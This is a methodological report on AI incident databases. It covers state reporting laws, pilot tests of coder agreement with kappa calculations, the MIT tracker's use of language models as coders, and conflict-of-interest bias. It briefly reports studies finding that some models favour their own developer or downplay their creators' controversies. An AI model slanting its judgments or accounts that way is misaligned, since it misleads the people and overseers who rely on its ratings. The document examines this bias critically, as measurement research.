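The states will instead release annual reports with anonymized, combined figures, starting in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The reports can't include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

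Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose. A report may describe a security flaw the developer has not yet fixed, and companies may be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs can't read what they write. But the state's figures will be hard to combine with public records. If California reports seven incidents and a public database holds five that seem to qualify, the total number of separate incidents could be from seven to twelve, because nobody outside the state government can tell which incidents appear in both.

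California's total may also be incomplete because a developer can comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California. New York has a similar option but requires the developer to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time.

The absence of a public report doesn't show that the developer failed to file a report or decided that the incident did not qualify. A field for official reports should have the values "confirmed by the developer", "confirmed by an authority", "alleged", "not publicly known" and "not assessed". A sixth value, "not filed", should require a statement from the developer or an official finding.

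Some documents under these laws are public. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If they remove information, they must generally describe the kind of information and the reason for removing it, and keep the full version for five years. A coder can then enter "withheld" with the company's reason and the date the five years end.

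## Testing whether coders agree

When a company's report omits the instructions a model received, one coder may enter "unknown", another may enter "withheld", and a third may infer an answer from the model's behavior. A small pilot can show how often coders disagree before anyone codes a thousand incidents, but few of the fields suggested for generative AI have been tested this way.

### Trying out a revised scheme

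A pilot needs written instructions, two coders who did not write them, and two separate samples of incidents.

1. Draw a first sample of about 100 incidents. Choose some at random, then add enough agent, chatbot and deepfake cases that each new field applies about 20 times.
2. Give both coders the same documents. They work separately and mark the passage behind each answer.
3. Calculate agreement for each field, because an average can hide a bad field among good ones.
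4. Discuss every disagreement and note where it came from: an overlooked passage, an unclear instruction, or a source that supports both answers.
5. Rewrite the unclear instructions, and merge values that the coders can't tell apart.
6. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on a second sample that played no part in the rewriting, and publish those figures.

A purely random sample usually contains too few rare cases to test whether coders agree on them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, and two coders independently labeled a random 150 of them. Only six of all the incidents fell under misinformation, so the sample had about an even chance of including none of those six.

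A targeted search for rare cases can also miss some of them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched AIID and AIAAIC for agent incidents by product name, tag and title, and kept 695. They then checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. A pilot should therefore include both cases found by targeted search and cases chosen at random.

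Coders need to work without seeing each other's answers because people tend to accept an answer that is already there. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second reviewer check all 487 records in a catalog of agent failures and security flaws. The paper rightly reports no agreement statistic, because the reviewer could see the first labels. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers marked whether they agreed with a language model's coding of 100 incidents. This is faster than coding from scratch, but it probably makes the model look more accurate. Even so, agreement at first fell short of the study's reference level.

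Better instructions can't resolve every disagreement. Paeth and colleagues treat some uncertainty in incident reports as unavoidable. Sidhu and colleagues explain that AIID hosts several schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. If a source supports two answers, coders should record both or enter "unknown", because forcing them to agree would hide the ambiguity.

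*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which sorts 156 technical failures by root cause, comes fairly close to the full procedure. Two raters labeled about a fifth of the failures using draft rules, settled their differences and revised the rules. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each, and a second set of labels for 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95 percent interval 0.75 to 1.00). But the five batches add up to the whole dataset, so the 31 incidents labeled twice could include some that had shaped the rules.

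Small samples can also give false confidence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its author and one engineer on 20 incidents and calls this strong evidence that the categories are unambiguous. But with only 20 incidents, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

### When 90 percent agreement is weak

Suppose two coders decide whether harm occurred in each of 100 incidents:

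| | Second coder: harm | Second coder: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: harm | 85 | 5 |
| First coder: no harm | 5 | 5 |

Each coder marks "realized harm" in 90 incidents, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce most of that agreement:

chance agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is low because the coders disagree about the unusual cases. At least one coder saw no harm in 15 incidents, but the coders agreed on only five of those. A researcher studying near misses would get a substantially different list from each coder.

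Fields for agents can have even higher percent agreement but be less reliable. Suppose two coders each mark "permission exceeded" in 4 of 100 incidents, but never in the same one. They disagree on all eight incidents that either of them marked, yet they agree on 92 percent of incidents overall. Chance agreement is slightly higher (0.96² + 0.04², or 0.923), so kappa is −0.04. The same problem could affect CSET's field for one AI interacting with another.

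Adding rare cases to the sample makes such problems visible, but it also changes kappa. Suppose each coder catches 80 percent of real breaches and wrongly marks 2 percent of the other incidents, and their errors are independent:

| Share of incidents with a real breach | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 40% | 85% | 0.66 |

The coders are equally good in both rows. A kappa of 0.66 from a sample with many agent incidents therefore shouldn't be quoted for a database in which agents are rare. Publishing the full table of matches and mismatches for each field lets other people adjust for this themselves.

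In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a counselor's replies were harmful in 100 dialogues, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with a language model's severity scores. Agreement ranged from 77.9 to 86.8 percent, which *MHSafeEval* calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly 65 to 80 percent.

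### The MIT tracker's pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study in June 2026 that tested whether language models could code incidents as consistently as experts. It chose ten incidents from AIID, one from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and classified each incident under five schemes. They had the same instructions as the models and were told not to use outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for every rating.

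Eight models then coded the same incidents: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

| Scheme | Ratings | Measure | Models with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten harm types per incident) | Weighted kappa | Several matched or beat the human figure |
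| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Four of eight scored below zero |
| Cause (entity, intent, timing) | 30 | Exact matches | All were comfortably above the human figure |
| Risk domain | 10 | Exact matches | Most were close to the human figure |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Exact matches | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

Before discussion, the two reviewers' agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on EU risk level. A model that reached 0.35 on severity would therefore count as matching human experts, but nobody should rely heavily on a severity rating from either. Kappa for severity may be low partly because one incident rarely causes all ten types of harm. Most of the 100 ratings were presumably at the lowest level, so a few disagreements could lower kappa considerably.

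On EU risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2 and both Google models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Errors across all the models and prompts tested had no strong direction, with 43 percent too high and 57 percent too low. The team attributes them mainly to confusion about how the risk levels differ.

To fix this, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their ratings and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each one alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on all five schemes.

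That result is encouraging but weak, because the team tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents whose errors it had written them to fix. Trying several prompts adds to the problem. If a model had a 60 percent chance of coding each incident correctly, whatever the prompt, the best of six independent attempts would still score at least 8 out of 10 about two times in three. The real attempts were less random than that, since Opus 4.6 usually repeats its answers, but only new incidents can show whether the clarifications help in general. Opus 4.6 may also have had an advantage because it had helped to write the instructions.

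Ten incidents are also too few for precise figures. If two coders agreed on seven of the ten and would be expected to agree on three by chance, kappa would be 0.57, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.98. The team acknowledges that changing a single label moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points. Comparing the models with a consensus favors them, as it did in the study of posts on X.

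### Newer validation results

The team announced a study covering more incidents, and a set of human-coded incidents reserved for later checks. Neither appears to have been published. The forthcoming article on agreement with experts may be only the pilot report, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative already promised it on its pages in May 2026.

Other researchers already use the tracker's ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes 44,940 of them, 30 for each of 1,498 incidents. The tracker's export has 30 per incident because it lists direct, indirect and inferred severity separately for each of ten harm types. The pilot compared only ten severity ratings per incident, so it gives no separate agreement figures for direct, indirect and inferred severity.

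Mengesha and colleagues, who include two members of the tracker's team, ran a second test on a different task, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku decided whether incidents matched a monitoring question. The first question was about injuries and damage from self-driving vehicles, and the second was about chatbots and self-harm. Three people rated a sample for the first question and four for the second, without seeing the model's answers.

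| Question | Decision | Kappa, model and humans | Kappa, humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Vehicles | Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles | Right kind of harm | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots | Right kind of harm | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model did better on the overall decision than on some of its parts. This can happen when the model and a person both label an incident "no match", but the model rejects it because it involves the wrong subject and the person rejects it because the harm doesn't fit. A project that checked only the final label would miss errors in the separate fields, and those errors would affect anyone who used the fields later.

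Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check that used one model, ran each question once and had too few raters to establish that the model is as good as a person. One human rater agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, and the team suspects that the rater may have seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that rater, the other three average about 0.75, still above the human figure.

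### Language models as coders

If a model codes the same incident differently each time, researchers can mistake noise for a trend. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was consistent 94 percent of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 only 69 percent. But a consistent model can still repeat the same mistake. *The CASE Framework* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 code 363 items under two wordings of a prompt. The answers differed on 16, for a kappa of 0.83. The paper correctly calls this a consistency check, since it compares two runs of one model rather than two coders.

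Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has three models vote on 6,639 incidents and treats their agreement as a sign of confidence. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of incidents. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together on about 1 incident in 1,000. If half of each model's errors come from articles that all three misclassify in the same way, they are wrong together on about 50 in 1,000. These shared errors would also raise the share of incidents on which all three agree, from about 73 percent to 86 percent.

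Some shared errors come from the source. AIID's mistake about who made GPT-J, for example, would mislead every model that relied on AIID, as well as a careful person with no other document. To catch such mistakes, a person has to compare a random sample of the unanimous answers with outside evidence. In the OWASP study, people checked the models' precision on security records but not on the 342 harm records from AIAAIC, and the study acknowledges that its harm counts are less reliable.

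Conflict of interest is another concern, since a model may grade incidents involving its own developer. Anthropic's models code the MIT tracker, and half of the pilot's candidates were Anthropic's. The OECD has used OpenAI's models throughout its monitor, including o3-mini to code harm type and severity in a version from early 2025. METR's catalogue has the same conflict.

The evidence of bias is mixed:

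- In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models scored customer-service conversations, and each favored its own model family most. GPT-5 did so least.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of humans and unrelated models, and found self-preference in most pairings.
- *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced one judge in its panel of three whenever that judge shared a developer with the model under evaluation. Safety ratings changed by at most 2 percentage points, and no change was statistically detectable. The other two judges may have limited the effect.
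- *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies, but when models from seven companies served as judges, it found no significant partiality toward their own company.

Most of these tests examine how a model judges other models' output. An incident coder usually reads a journalist's account of what a company's product did, so a preference for a familiar writing style should matter less, and bias toward the company should matter more. Nobody appears to have tested this on incident records.

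*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses safeguards that an incident database could copy. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored no Anthropic models, and a second judge from another developer rescored every pair of responses. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' assessments. Hiding names would work less well for incidents, because a model may recognize a famous case from its details.

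A database can also estimate the bias by having two models code the same incidents:

bias = (A's rating − B's rating, on incidents involving A's developer) − (A's rating − B's rating, on all other incidents)

If model A gives its own developer's incidents an average severity of 2.6 and model B gives them 3.0, A appears to underrate them by 0.4. But if A also rates other incidents 0.1 lower than B does, only 0.3 of that gap is specific to its developer's incidents. Model B should come from a company that doesn't compete closely with A's, because the same gap would appear if B rated a rival's incidents too severely.

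### Which fields have agreement figures

The figures in the table are kappas.

| Fields | Closest published test | No figure found |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Scores for posts on X, which also measure severity: 0.70 | Grades A to E |
| Causes and parties | Wang and colleagues' types of interaction failure: 0.74 to 0.93 | Separate fields for the model, scaffold and system prompt; confidence markers |
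| Intent, safeguard and attacker | MIT's causal scheme, on ten incidents | Who wanted the harm; whether a safeguard failed; who manipulated the system |
| Autonomy | Two levels, low and high: 0.95 | Autonomy allowed, granted and exercised; human attention |
| Agent actions | None | Permissions, type of breach, reversibility |
| Harm severity | Ten harm types: 0.31 | Psychological and epistemic harm; child sexual exploitation |
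| Chatbot's role in psychological harm | Four types of involvement in psychosis, on 28 patients: about 0.68 | Role values such as "reinforced" or "failed to intervene" |
| Potential severity | None | The rating and the barrier's dependability |
| Legal conditions | EU risk level, on ten incidents: 0.56 | The conditions for a serious or critical safety incident |

The agreement figure for autonomy is very recent and seems to be the first for agent incidents. Wang and colleagues revised their categories over sixteen rounds and then coded 139 incidents independently. They used only two levels of autonomy because incident reports rarely contain enough detail to make finer distinctions reliably. Their result supports a simple field that records whether a person took part in each step or the agent worked alone between check-ins. It doesn't show that coders could distinguish the permission a user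 granted from the permission a product allowed. The two coders also developed the categories, so people who have only the written instructions may agree less.

Kumar and colleagues had similar trouble with detailed fields. They left tool privileges and the performance of safeguards out of their analysis because too few sources covered them. They marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable on the question of who acted. By their labels, 33 percent of the cases in which an agent acted involved realized harm, but they calculated that the share could be from 27 to 42 percent, depending on how they assigned the debatable records. A project that can't afford a second coder could publish a range like this for every field it hasn't tested.
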